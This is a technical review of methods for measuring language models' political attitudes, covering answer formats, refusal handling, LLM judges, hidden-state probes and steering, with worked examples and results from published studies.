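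Their proof uses the formula above. Since α is never more than 1, dividing by it cannot lower the probability of a correct answer that the constraint permits. The proof also holds for the family example, where "Very important" stays at 30 per cent and "Not very important" rises from 0.5 to 25 per cent. A rise in the correct answer's probability is all that counts on an exam, but an attitude question has no correct answer. The researcher wants to measure the balance between the permitted options, which the mask has changed.

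The distortion shrinks as α approaches 1, so it should be small when the instructions already lead the model to write one of the options. Researchers with access to the probabilities could report α for each question. Single-letter labels avoid the two-step problem, but they bring back the model's preferences for particular letters.

### Asking for a format

Asking for a particular format can change the answer, even without masking. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) gave the models 31 prompts with many equally good answers, such as "Name a tree", and asked for a one-word answer either as plain text or in JSON. On the most open prompt, "Pick a word", asking for JSON raised the share of replies giving the most common answer ("serendipity") from 41 to 64 per cent and reduced the number of different words from 52 to 36.

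Across all the prompts, Parikh measured how surprising each model's answers were given the answers of the other 43. Asking for JSON lowered the average from 1.80 to 1.58 bits, and also forcing the format during decoding lowered it by only a further 0.03 bits. Asking for XML, another data format that models often write, had a similar effect to asking for JSON. YAML and CSV had no reliable effect across the full set, and plain square brackets made the answers slightly more varied.

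The most common answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories, so JSON mostly reinforced answers that were already popular. Individual models could still change completely, though, as when Claude Fable 5, over 20 runs, never named cerulean as its colour in ordinary chat but always did in JSON. Only six of the 44 models shifted on the overall measure by more than chance would explain, and all six moved towards the answers that other models gave.

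Nobody knows whether opinions on abortion would narrow as much as choices of colour, which do not express an attitude. If they do, a survey that collects answers in JSON will make models look more alike than they are in conversation.

### Eight response methods compared

Ahnert and colleagues tested how these choices affect survey answers, using 32 million simulated responses. They applied their eight methods to ten open models and four surveys of political attitudes, two from the United States and two from Germany. They told each model that it was a political scientist predicting how a described person would respond. The study therefore measures how well models predict people's answers, not the models' own attitudes.

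To test stability, the researchers presented the options as full text or with letters, and in the original or reversed order, then checked how well the four sets of answers agreed. The table gives the agreement score, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. In restricted choice, the model must fill in a JSON field with one of the options.

| Method | 1–3 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 32–70 billion |
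|---|---|---|---|
| First-token scoring | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| First token, only options allowed | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Restricted choice | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Reasoning, then restricted choice | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Stated probability for each option | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Open answer, then classified | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

Written answers were far more consistent in larger models, but first-token scores were not. Allowing only the options as first tokens nearly doubled agreement in the largest models, perhaps because ordinary first-token scoring can miss an option outside the short list of likely tokens. Restricted choice was almost as stable as open answers, which suggests that masking did little harm here. The prompts already asked for the required format, so α was probably high.

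Restricted choice also improved accuracy. On the two German surveys, where voters had nine or ten options, it raised the average score, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts every option equally, by 0.225 and 0.241 over first-token scoring. On the American surveys, the gain was less than 0.03. Part of the advantage came from avoiding invalid answers. Asking the model to state a probability for each option best captured the spread of opinion within groups on most of the surveys.

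The stability results probably apply to a model's own attitudes too, since an answer should not depend on whether an option has a letter beside it. The accuracy results cannot apply in the same way, because there is no human answer to compare with. Ahnert and colleagues also point out that perfect agreement between repeated predictions is not always desirable. A short description of a person does not determine how they vote, so a method that always returns the same prediction may be overconfident.

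### Forced answers, open answers and reasoning

The dispute over forced answers predates these comparisons. In 2024 Röttger and colleagues published *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, named after the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire. According to a summary by Ahnert and colleagues, the paper found that formatting instructions and demands such as "take a clear stance" change which option a model chooses. Röttger and colleagues therefore argued for evaluating models on open-ended answers.

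Later studies have confirmed that the two approaches differ. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the same 62-statement test to eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. The test places the respondent on an economic and a social axis, each running from −10 to 10. In one version, the researchers read the probabilities of the answer labels directly. In another, the model first wrote a free reply, and the researchers then asked which option matched it and read the label probabilities at that point. Writing a reply first and asking for explicit reasoning both systematically changed the coordinates. However, the direct comparison used only 12 exactly matched prompts per model, and the second version still ends in a first-token score, so letter bias may still affect it.

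*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) compared multiple-choice answers with free replies of up to 50 words on ten contentious topics. In seven open models, the matched scores fell on the same side of the scale 70.6 per cent of the time and correlated at 0.58, which means the two formats share about a third of their variance. Format alone does not explain all of the disagreement, because some of it comes from errors in scoring the free text, and because the multiple-choice questions sometimes asked for agreement with a claim while the open ones asked about the issue.

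Researchers have not settled whether a model should reason before it answers. Libovický recommends it. Ahnert and colleagues found that the reasoning modes of two Qwen 3 models did not consistently bring predictions closer to real voters, and sometimes made them worse. In the mathematics problems, a draft helped because the model had something to work out. On an attitude question, the draft may instead supply arguments that change the answer, though nobody has shown that it pushes answers in a particular direction. A researcher who wants to know what users of a reasoning assistant see should let it reason, because it reasons before replying to them. The results then describe the model with its reasoning switched on, and comparing them with another model's direct answers would mix the effect of reasoning with the differences between the models.

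### Turning text into a score

The simplest parser is a set of rules, such as one that looks for a number on the answer scale. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, used rules to parse ten commercial models' answers to questions from the European Social Survey. Many replies were a single number and needed no interpretation. The researchers checked 127 of the others by hand and found that the rules had handled 97.6 per cent correctly. But most of the 127 were refusals or invalid answers, so the check gives little evidence of how well rules handle long, qualified answers.

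A trained classifier like Wang and colleagues' handles such replies better, but someone has to label examples for it first. Many researchers now skip the labeling and use another language model as a judge, which can score almost any text but makes mistakes that are harder to predict.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) analysed 7,500 conversations with six AI systems. In each, a scripted user revealed a political view, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two judge models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, classified whether each reply took a position and then scored any position from 0 to 10. They agreed on whether a reply took a position 93.9 per cent of the time, and their scores correlated at 0.923.

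The judges often gave the shortest answers the wrong score. When asked for the last time whether Nazism "was evil or not", most systems answered "Yes". The judges saw the reply without the question, and in many cases one scored it 5 and the other 0, although in context it deserved a 10. Between the second and third answers, Gemma's average condemnation score fell from 10.00 to 5.26, and Grok's from 9.98 to 7.30. Timoneda corrected the scores with a rule that counts a short affirmative reply as a 10, and both averages rose to 10.00. Without the correction, the audit would have wrongly reported that two systems soften their view of Nazism under pressure. Showing the judges the question would probably have prevented the error.

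Agreement between the two judges was high overall but weak on gun control, where their scores correlated at only 0.400. That topic accounted for 507 of the 806 cases in which they differed by three points or more.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used three smaller models as judges and took the median of their scores on a five-point scale. For the seven open models, each pair of judges put a reply in the same category (for, neutral or against) 70 to 78 per cent of the time. For three closed models, agreement fell to between 40 and 58 per cent. The median matched human raters better, falling within one point of their scores on 95 per cent of the 200 replies checked, all from open models.

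The choice of judge affects some statistics more than others. The researchers changed politically loaded words in each question, such as replacing "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants", to see whether models' answers would shift to match. The average shift typically differed by only 0.09 points between judges, but the share of free-text answers that switched sides ranged from 7.8 to 20.5 per cent depending on the judge. Judges' errors partly cancel in an average, whereas a small error near the midpoint can move an answer to the other side.

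### Refusals as missing data

The questions that models refuse differ from those they answer, just as people who decline to answer a poll differ from those who respond. In Wightman and colleagues' survey, refusal rates ranged from 0.8 per cent for Mistral Large to 20.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. To compare all ten models on the same questions, the researchers dropped eight questions that at least one model had not answered. Most of these concerned controversial topics or specific institutions, so the remaining survey was milder than the original.

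Dropping the eight questions that some models would not answer also changed the comparison between models. Wightman and colleagues measured how close each model's answers were to those of European respondents, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without those questions, GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.607 to 0.581 and Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 0.746 to 0.745, which widened the gap between the two models by nearly a fifth.

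Other researchers retry prompts that fail. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, who told models about a user's background before each question, resubmitted each failed prompt up to five times. Retrying can hide how often a model refuses. If a model refuses 90 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent, a researcher who allows six attempts will record an answer in 47 per cent of cases (1 − 0.9^6). The study limits this problem by also reporting the refusal rate on the first attempt, which was 17.9 per cent for Claude Haiku 5.5.

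Retries do not always produce a usable answer, and failures can be more common for some kinds of prompt than for others. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59 per cent of these prompts after retries, and it failed more often when the prompt described the user as conservative. An average of the usable answers would have overrepresented its answers to liberal users, so the researchers left the model out of that analysis.

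Timoneda's audit shows how much the treatment of refusals can affect the results. It counts a reply as a refusal if the system declines to give its own view, even if it sets out both sides. The scripted users had five levels of political identity, which on abortion, for example, ran from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The table shows how many points a system's answer moved towards the user's side with each step between levels, first with refusals left out and then with refusals scored as 5, the middle of the scale.

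| System and topic | Answers refused | Shift per step, refusals left out | Shift per step, refusals scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, abortion | 7% | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, abortion | 76% | 1.53 | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.3, abortion | 85% | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, abortion | 92% | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 4, climate change | 16% | 0.20 | 0.69 |

Scoring refusals as 5 usually makes a system look steadier, because most of its answers then get the same score. On climate, however, it makes Gemma look less steady. Gemma mostly refused to answer users who doubted climate science and told the others that warming is real and serious, so scoring the refusals as 5 creates a difference in position between the two groups that its actual answers hardly show.

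Leaving refusals out is also a problem, because the system may answer different kinds of users at different rates. Claude answered 35 per cent of the time when the user was strongly conservative and 5 per cent when the user was strongly liberal. Timoneda therefore calculated bounds with a method from economics, which assumes that changing the user's identity in one direction can only add answers. The group with more answers then contains some extra ones, but nobody knows which. Removing the extra share from the top of that group's scores, and then from the bottom instead, gives the smallest and largest differences consistent with the data.

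For Claude, the difference between answers to strongly liberal and strongly conservative users lies between −0.43 and 4.57 points, so it could be zero. For DeepSeek, it lies between 7.77 and 8.39. DeepSeek refused to answer most users in both groups, but the answers it did give to one group were nearly opposite to those it gave to the other.

A refusal can also favor one side. In a pilot with an earlier GPT model, the judges set aside 555 of 700 answers about abortion, nearly all as refusals. Timoneda had already scored the same answers by hand and had placed 208 of the 555 slightly on the side of legal abortion and none on the other side. Counting such replies as missing or neutral removes that lean from the score. However, only one person did the hand scoring, and the answers all came from one model.

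A researcher who wants to know what a model tends to say to users needs both the refusal rate and the average position for each group of users. An overall average of 5 can come from a model that refuses everyone, one that gives everyone a balanced answer, or one that agrees with each side in turn.

### Combining the answers

The last step reduces many scores to one figure. Wightman and colleagues asked each question 20 times and kept the most common answer, which brings back much of the bias of greedy decoding. This discarded little for Claude Opus 4.6, which gave the same answer in all 20 runs on 77 per cent of questions. DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15 per cent, and about a quarter of its answers differed from the most common one. The researchers repeated the analysis with the variation included, and their results held.

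How closely a model appears to match people also depends on the summary measure. Libovický found only a weak correlation between two common measures, the squared distance between answers and the divergence between distributions. Both treat each question separately. Libovický also measured whether answers to different questions correlate as they do in people, and found that a model can match human averages well without reproducing these correlations.

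Questionnaires with their own scoring formulas add further distortions. Debevc and colleagues reconstructed the formula behind the Political Compass Test by submitting 372 random sets of answers to its website. Only 18 statements affect the economic axis and 43 affect the social axis, but each economic statement counts more than twice as much as a social one. Random answers therefore produce scores that spread 1.6 times as widely on the economic axis as on the social axis.

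In the reconstruction, a model that ignores the statements and always picks the first option, "Strongly disagree", also scores 0.0 on the economic axis and 4.36 on the social axis, which would make it look clearly authoritarian. Repeating the test with the options and their labels reversed, then averaging the results, moves that model to the exact centre of the compass, where a model that guesses at random also lands. The smallest model in the study scored at the centre under every persona the researchers gave it, including those meant to push it towards a corner, so its position was not a sign of moderation.

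## Fitting a probe that reads an attitude from hidden states

A probe reads a model's hidden states before the model has written anything, so there is no reply to parse. To find out how an attitude shows up in those states, the researcher needs texts whose leaning is already known.

1. Write a contrast set, which is two groups of texts that differ in the attitude and in as little else as possible.
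2. Run the model on every text and record the hidden states.
3. Choose a layer and a token position, which leaves one vector per text.
4. Fit a direction that separates the two groups of vectors.
5. Test the direction on texts held back from the fitting.
6. Score new inputs by how far they lie along the direction.

Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built such a set to study how the open model Qwen3-32B represents short-term and long-term aims. One of their 500 questions asks what to consider when planning an initiative, and its two continuations are "What we can deliver in the next 30 days" and "What position we want in 10 years". The software feeds the model the question with each continuation in turn and records the hidden states, without having the model choose between them. They fitted their probes on 400 of the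 questions, which gave 800 vectors, and tested them on the other 100.

The simplest direction is the difference of means. If μ1 is the average vector of the texts in favour of something and μ0 the average of the texts against it, then

d = μ1 − μ0

score(h) = d · h − d · (μ1 + μ0)/2

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers of two vectors and adding up the results. The second term puts the zero point halfway between the two averages, so a positive score counts as "in favour".

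Logistic regression searches for the weights w, one for each number in the hidden state, and the constant b that best predict the labels:

p(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

minimise −Σ [y log p(h) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(h))] + λ‖w‖²

Here y is 1 for a text in favour and 0 for a text against, and p(h) is the probability the probe gives to "in favour". The sum grows when the probe gives a high probability to the wrong label. The last term keeps the weights small, and λ sets how strongly. The weights need this limit because hidden states have thousands of numbers and contrast sets often have only a few hundred texts. With more numbers than texts, some direction will almost always separate the training texts perfectly, even if the labels are random, so only accuracy on held-out texts counts as evidence.

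### A worked example

Two numbers per hidden state are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two texts in favour of a carbon tax have the vectors (4, 1) and (6, 3), and two texts against it have (1, 2) and (3, 4). The averages are μ1 = (5, 2) and μ0 = (2, 3), so d = (3, −1). The midpoint between the averages is (3.5, 2.5), and its product with d is 10.5 − 2.5 = 8. For a hidden state (h1, h2), the score is therefore

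score = 3h1 − h2 − 8

The four texts score 3, 7, −7 and −3, all on the correct side of zero. A fifth text at (5, 4) scores 15 − 4 − 8 = 3, so the probe classifies it as in favour.

Logistic regression may classify the fifth text differently. With a very large λ, its direction is the same as the difference of means. As λ shrinks, the direction turns towards (1, −1), which leaves the widest gap between the two groups. The score along that direction is h1 − h2 − 1, which is exactly 0 for the fifth text, giving a probability of 50 per cent. The difference of means classifies the same text as in favour, even though both directions separate the four training texts perfectly.

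### Pairs of opposite statements without labels

Some methods don't need labels. The researcher writes pairs of opposite statements on the same topic, such as one for higher taxes on the wealthy and one against, and subtracts the hidden state for one from the hidden state for the other. This cancels much of what the two statements share, including the topic. The method then finds the direction along which these differences vary most (the first principal component), assuming that the opposition is the largest thing the pairs have in common. The standard calculation first removes the average difference. If every pair is subtracted in the same order, this removes the contrast the researcher wants, so the researcher mixes the order. The researcher still needs a known example to tell which end of the resulting direction is which.

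*Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with the two labelled ones on eight open models. GPT-4o wrote left-leaning and right-leaning statements based on 970 news headlines, covering economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions. The table gives the accuracy on held-out statements for five of the models, averaged over the four areas. Guessing would give about 50 per cent.

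| Model | Logistic regression | Difference of means | Label-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | 92.8% | 74.7% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 96.5% | 92.3% | 84.3% |
| Gemma, 7B | 94.9% | 87.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 96.0% | 91.5% | 83.8% |
| Mistral, 7B | 95.0% | 89.5% | 54.4% |

Each figure comes from the best-performing layer, which slightly inflates the results for all three methods. Even so, the label-free direction performed close to chance in two of these models. Two statements can differ most in something other than politics, such as tone, and the method cannot distinguish these differences without labels.

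### Which layer and which token

Researchers usually fit a separate probe at every layer and compare them. The last layer's vectors are used to predict the next token and may have lost other information. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) compared layers in ten models using 58 properties of words, such as how pleasant or concrete people find them. The final layer was not the best for any property in any model. The results also depended on how they extracted the vectors, with probe performance peaking later and more sharply for words read in isolation than for words read in sentences. The study covered properties of words, not attitudes, but it is a good reason to try every layer. Researchers should then pick the layer on one set of texts and report accuracy on another, because the best score from thirty or more layers will overstate how well the probe works.

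Many researchers, including Hu and colleagues, use the hidden state at the last token, which can draw on the whole text. Mráz and Shenk instead averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of the continuation, because they planned to add the direction back at every token the model wrote and expected an average to suit that better. Averaging also gives some protection against picking a single uninformative token.

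Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found that this risk is real in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. They studied the same contrast between short-term and long-term aims in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, using 300 pairs of choices that avoided explicit time words. In this model's chat format, the marker that closes the user's message is followed by a line break, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the word "assistant" and another line break, so every prompt ends with the same token. They first took their reading at that final line break and later moved it to the last word of the choice.

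| Position of the reading | Length of the difference of means | Best probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trailing line break | 2.62 | about 93% |
| Last word of the choice | 30.30 | 99.2% |

They describe the earlier vector as essentially noise. That seems too harsh, because a probe cannot reach 93 per cent on noise. Attention must have carried some of the meaning forward to the line break. The length of 2.62 is also hard to judge on its own, since hidden states can be larger at some positions than at others. But the mistake could easily have gone unnoticed, because most people would be pleased with 93 per cent.

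The rest of their procedure was careful. They kept both halves of a pair on the same side of the split, so the probe was never tested on a question it had seen in training, and probes fitted to shuffled labels scored about 50 per cent. The test set held 60 pairs, or 120 texts, so 99.2 per cent means one error and 93 per cent about eight. The probe also scored above 95 per cent on a second set of choices that did use explicit time words. But accuracy was already about 80 per cent at the earliest layer, which suggests that the probe could classify many of the texts from vocabulary alone.

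The right place to read the hidden states depends on what the researcher wants to measure. A reading at the last word of a text captures how the model represents that text, but to measure what the model is about to choose, a researcher should read after the question has ended. In a separate experiment, Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked the model to choose between two investments. At the marker closing the user's message, the hidden states of prompts that led to the early option overlapped heavily with those of prompts that led to the late one. The two groups were clearly separated by the time the model reached the word "assistant".

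### Politicians' ideology in attention heads

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) looked for a scale running from liberal to conservative. They labeled 552 politicians from the 2019–2021 Congress with DW-NOMINATE scores, which political scientists calculate from lawmakers' votes and which run from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). For each politician, they asked the model for a statement by that person and started the reply with "In 2019, [NAME] said that".

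They read the vectors of individual attention heads and not the full hidden state. Attention in each layer consists of parallel units called heads, and each head computes its own short vector. Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so the researchers fitted 1,024 probes. Because the label is a number and not a category, they used ridge regression:

minimise Σ (y − θ · x)² + λ‖θ‖²

Here x is the head's vector, y is the politician's score, and θ is the vector of weights. They fitted the probes on half the politicians and predicted the scores of the other half, then swapped the halves.

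The best single head in each of the three models predicted the held-out politicians' scores with a rank correlation of 0.85 to 0.86. Averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads raised this to between 0.864 and 0.885. Probes that could also fit curves did about equally well, which supports the idea that the models represent ideology along a straight line. With shuffled labels, the best heads reached only about 0.15.

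Party membership accounts for much of the 0.854 correlation. If the two parties are equally large and their scores don't overlap, a probe that separates the parties perfectly but orders the members of each at random gets a correlation of 0.75. A correlation of 0.854 then implies a correlation of only about 0.4 within each party. So the probes seem to distinguish moderates from hardliners, but much less well than the overall correlation suggests.

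A model given little more than a name might also be recalling memorised voting scores. Kim and colleagues therefore applied the same probes, without refitting them, to prompts asking for a statement from each of 400 American news outlets. The predictions correlated with outside ratings of the outlets' political slant at 0.798, 0.764 and 0.720 in the three models, which memorised voting scores could not have produced. The probe's reading also changed from liberal to conservative within a single essay as the model moved from one side's arguments to the other's. The reading appears to follow the viewpoint in the passage, but these results don't show whether that viewpoint is ever the model's own.

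### Party in 190,491 tweets

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used politicians' tweets instead of their names. The contrast set was 190,491 tweets by members of Congress from 2016 to 2023, labelled by party. Tam ran each tweet through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, took the full hidden state at the last token and fitted a logistic regression at each of the 32 layers.

Tam reports the results as AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the first five layers, passed 0.92 at layer 14, and then rose slowly to 0.945 at the last layer. The last layer was therefore the best, unlike in Tikhomirova and Wulff's results.

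At layer 18, which Tam used for the rest of the work, the fitted probe had an AUC of 0.945, or 0.935 under cross-validation, while the difference of means reached only 0.715. A small invented example shows how such a gap can arise. Two Republican tweets lie at (2, 3) and (6, 7), and two Democratic tweets lie at (0, 0) and (4, 4). The second number minus the first is 1 for both Republican tweets and 0 for both Democratic ones, but the two numbers also rise and fall together for some unrelated reason, such as the topic. The difference of means is (2, 3), which mostly follows that shared movement. Taking the dot product of each tweet with (2, 3) gives the Republican tweets scores of 13 and 33 and the Democratic ones 0 and 20. One of the four Republican–Democratic pairs is in the wrong order, so the AUC is 0.75. The direction (−1, 1) cancels the shared movement and has an AUC of 1.

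Tam may be right that the model represents party in several dimensions, but the gap Tam cites is weak evidence for it. In the example, a single direction holds all the information about party, and Tam's fitted probe is also a single direction.

When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4 per cent of the time. This accuracy is on a different scale from the AUC of 0.945, so the gap between them does not show that the hidden states contain far more information about party than the model's answers do. Accuracy counts correct labels, so it depends on where the line between the parties falls, while AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Tweets without political content, such as Tam's example of Senator Rand Paul's yearly "Happy Festivus", also affect the two differently. Suppose half of each party's tweets are like that and the other half clearly reveal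 the party. The best possible accuracy is then 75 per cent, because the party can only be guessed for half the tweets. The best possible AUC is 0.875, because AUC compares pairs of tweets, one from each party, and the order has to be guessed only in the quarter of pairs where both tweets lack political content.

On the same assumptions, an AUC of 0.945 corresponds to an accuracy of about 83 per cent. That still leaves a gap of nearly 20 points, but the probe also had the advantage of training on labelled tweets, while the model was given only a question. A fairer test would score the direct answer by AUC too, using the probability the model gives to "Republican" as each tweet's score.

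### Steering

A probe can find information that the model never uses in its replies. To test whether a direction affects the output, researchers add it to the hidden states while the model is writing, which is known as steering:

h′ = h + α d̂

Here d̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength. A positive α pushes towards one attitude and a negative α towards the other. Kim and colleagues applied a version of this to their most predictive heads, multiplying α by the usual spread of each head's values. They had three models write 1,134 short essays on nine issues. GPT-4o scored each essay's slant, and its ratings agreed closely with those of ten human raters. The correlation between α and the slant was 0.607 for Llama and just under 0.4 for the other two models. The correlation was strongest on immigration and abortion. The text became incoherent when α was above 30 or below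 −30.

Any large push might change an answer, so Mráz and Shenk also tested random directions of the same length for comparison. With their own direction at layer 44, the share of long-term choices on held-out questions ranged from 33.7 per cent at the strongest negative setting to 93.1 per cent at the strongest positive one, against 76.8 per cent without steering. The random directions moved the share by at most 5.6 points. Steering also affected choices about money. Without it, the model was indifferent between an amount now and about 2.7 times as much later, averaged over delays from an hour to ten years. Steering at layer 40 raised that ratio to 8.3 when applied one way and lowered it to 1.1 when applied the other way. These pushes were large, up to 63 per cent of the hidden state's normal length in the multiple-choice test, so the results show that the direction can change the model's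 choices, but not how much it affects them in ordinary use.

Steering can also undermine the measurement by making answers unusable. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, steered Llama 3.1 8B along a difference of means and moved its position on the Political Compass Test in five languages. Almost every answer in English stayed usable, but in Turkish, steering it in the liberal direction raised the number of unusable answers from 0.6 to 32.8 out of 62, so the new position was based on less than half of the test.

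The best layer for reading an attitude may not be the best one for steering. Rios-Sialer and colleagues read their direction most accurately at layer 26, but steering with it changed the output most between layers 19 and 22. Tam chose layer 18 of 32 partly because no later layers would process a change made at the last one.

Tam steered the model on 150 prompts, pushing the hidden state by 15 to 30 per cent of its length. In some of the published completions, the model's position reversed completely. Given "Medicare for All would", the model wrote of "a more equitable and effective way to provide healthcare" when pushed left and "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed right. It attributed the second phrase to a real Republican congressman, but Tam could find no source for it. On a question about where to move, the model named Austin and Portland when pushed in one direction and Oklahoma City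 and Omaha when pushed in the other, while its advice on cars and home energy did not take on a political slant. Some completions did not go the expected way. Both pushes produced arguments against repealing Obamacare. On enlarging the Supreme Court, the model warned against it when pushed left and defended its legality when pushed right, roughly the reverse of the parties' positions.

Tam also removed the direction, a procedure called ablation:

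h′ = h − (d̂ · h) d̂

This sets the hidden state's score along d̂ to zero and leaves everything else unchanged. If the direction held all of the model's partisanship, the completions should have become neutral. The one about Bernie Sanders did become neutral, a plain biographical sentence. But the model still took a conservative line on Medicare for All, calling it "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", and a liberal line on Obamacare, warning that repealing it would cause a public health crisis.

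Tam offers three possible explanations. The model's general lean may be spread through its weights rather than concentrated in one direction, party may take up more than one dimension, or later layers may rebuild what Tam removed at layer 18. A general lean to the left would explain the Obamacare completion but not the Medicare one. Fitting a second probe to what remains after the first removal would test whether party takes up more than one dimension, and removing the direction at every layer would test whether later layers rebuild it.

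## What probes recover that answers leave out

Researchers fit probes, despite the extra work, because they expect a model's hidden states to contain an evaluation that its answer distorts or omits.

1. While the model reads the question, its middle layers form an evaluation of the subject.
2. Later computation turns this evaluation into a reply. The model picks a letter, fits the required format and follows its output policy, which is the trained tendency that decides how much of an internal evaluation appears in a given kind of reply.
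3. A researcher who reads the hidden states before that later computation gets the evaluation without the distortions.

The argument depends on the order of events inside the model. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) tested that order in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* by fitting probes to two small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, as they read school science questions with four options. They took readings at the line break after the last option and at the words "Answer: (" just before the reply. At the line break, the probe could already identify the winning option in the middle layers, but at "Answer: (" it could do so reliably only in later layers.

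They then shuffled the letters but left the options in order, so the second option might be labeled D. Without refitting, the probe at the line break still predicted the winning option's place in the list but no longer predicted its letter. Near the reply, the late layers encoded the new letter instead. These models therefore seem to choose an option first and look up its letter afterwards. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) describes a similar order at the last position of the prompt, where one to three middle layers select the answer and later layers raise the probability of its letter.

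This is good evidence that an early reading avoids a preference for letters, but not that it avoids a preference for positions. The early signal identifies the model's choice by its place in the list, so a preference for the first option could already be part of it. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) adds to this worry by showing that when models write multiple-choice questions, their hidden states indicate where the correct answer will go, and that this signal appears across many layers instead of only the last few. All of this evidence also comes from questions with correct answers, and a model may not process an attitude question, such as one about abortion, in the same order.

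The table applies the argument to each of the biases that affect answers.

| Bias in answers | Does an earlier reading avoid it? |
|---|---|
| Preference for a letter | Yes, if the reading comes before the model looks up the letter, or if the prompt has no letters |
| Preference for a position | No, if the prompt lists the options |
| Sampling | Yes, because a fixed prompt gives fixed hidden states, unless the model first writes out its reasoning |
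| Format and parsing | Yes, unless parsed answers supply the probe's labels |
| Refusal | Partly: the probe scores every prompt, including those on which the model has no leaning |
| Output policy | Yes, if the model forms the evaluation separately from the decision to express it |

An earlier reading also does not avoid the effects of assistant training, which changes the hidden states as well as the replies.

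### Pairs that models decline to compare

In one of the early tests of this argument, *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked models which of two words was more positive. Models will compare "sad" and "happy" but often decline to compare two ethnic groups. The researchers therefore fitted a probe on pairs that models will compare and applied it to pairs they decline to compare.

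The probe uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(θ · h(a)) / (exp(θ · h(a)) + exp(θ · h(b)))

Here h(a) and h(b) are the hidden states at the two words, and θ is the fitted direction. Each word gets a score, θ · h, and the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. If "happy" scores 1.2 and "calm" scores 0.7, the probability that the model prefers "happy" is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), or 62 per cent.

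The harmless training pairs came from three sets: moral and immoral actions, positive and negative emotions, and larger and smaller numbers. For seven of the thirteen models, the researchers used the model's own answers as labels. The other six could not answer reliably or were older models, so for these they used labels based on how people had sorted the words. Probes trained on one set predicted the labels in the other two with about 93 per cent accuracy. In tests within each set, probes averaged 95 per cent accuracy on layers between 30 and 60 per cent of the way through the model, and 84 per cent on the other layers. This fits the claim that evaluations form in the middle layers.

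Tang and colleagues then counted how often the probe ranked a member of one group above a member of another. In Mistral 7B, European countries won 65.6 per cent of comparisons with African ones, and left-wing ideologies won 59.6 per cent against right-wing ones. (Tang and colleagues write in one sentence that nearly all the models prefer African countries, but their table shows Europe ahead in ten of the thirteen.) Left-wing ideologies won most comparisons in every model except a version of GPT-J further trained on posts from a far-right message board. Their share was 71.3 per cent in the original GPT-J and 44.7 per cent in that version. This is the most convincing result in the study, because the extra training had a known political direction and the probe's results shifted the same way.

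It is less clear that the probe measures a preference. The prompt names one word and then the other, so the first word's hidden state cannot contain a comparison with the second. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, points out that a linear probe on the difference between two items scores each item separately and subtracts one score from the other. In Tang and colleagues' probe, the score is how positively the model represents a word. English text describes Europe more favourably than Africa, and a model trained largely on such text may encode this because it helps predict the next word. Encoding this pattern does not establish which continent the model would favour if it answered.

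### Comparing probes with people

A claim that a model has information its answers leave out is easier to check against a standard outside the model. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) used human ratings of text quality as that standard in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*. They showed a model two summaries, stories or chat replies and asked, for example, which was more coherent. They then completed the answer both ways, "Choice 1" and "Choice 2", and recorded the last layer's hidden state at the number each time. They subtracted the average state for each number, which removed most of the difference due to the words "1" and "2" themselves. A probe then classified the remaining difference between the two states.

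For comparison, they averaged the probabilities the model gave to "1" and "2" over both orders of the texts, so a steady preference for one position cannot explain the results. They tested models from four families, with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters, on text quality and common-sense reasoning. In every model but the smallest, a probe trained without labels agreed better with the human answers than the model's own choices did. Probes trained with labels did better still, but their success is weaker evidence because they had learned from human ratings that the prompted model never saw. However, labelled probes also beat versions of Gemma 2 that the researchers had trained further on the same 5,000 labelled examples to give the answers directly.

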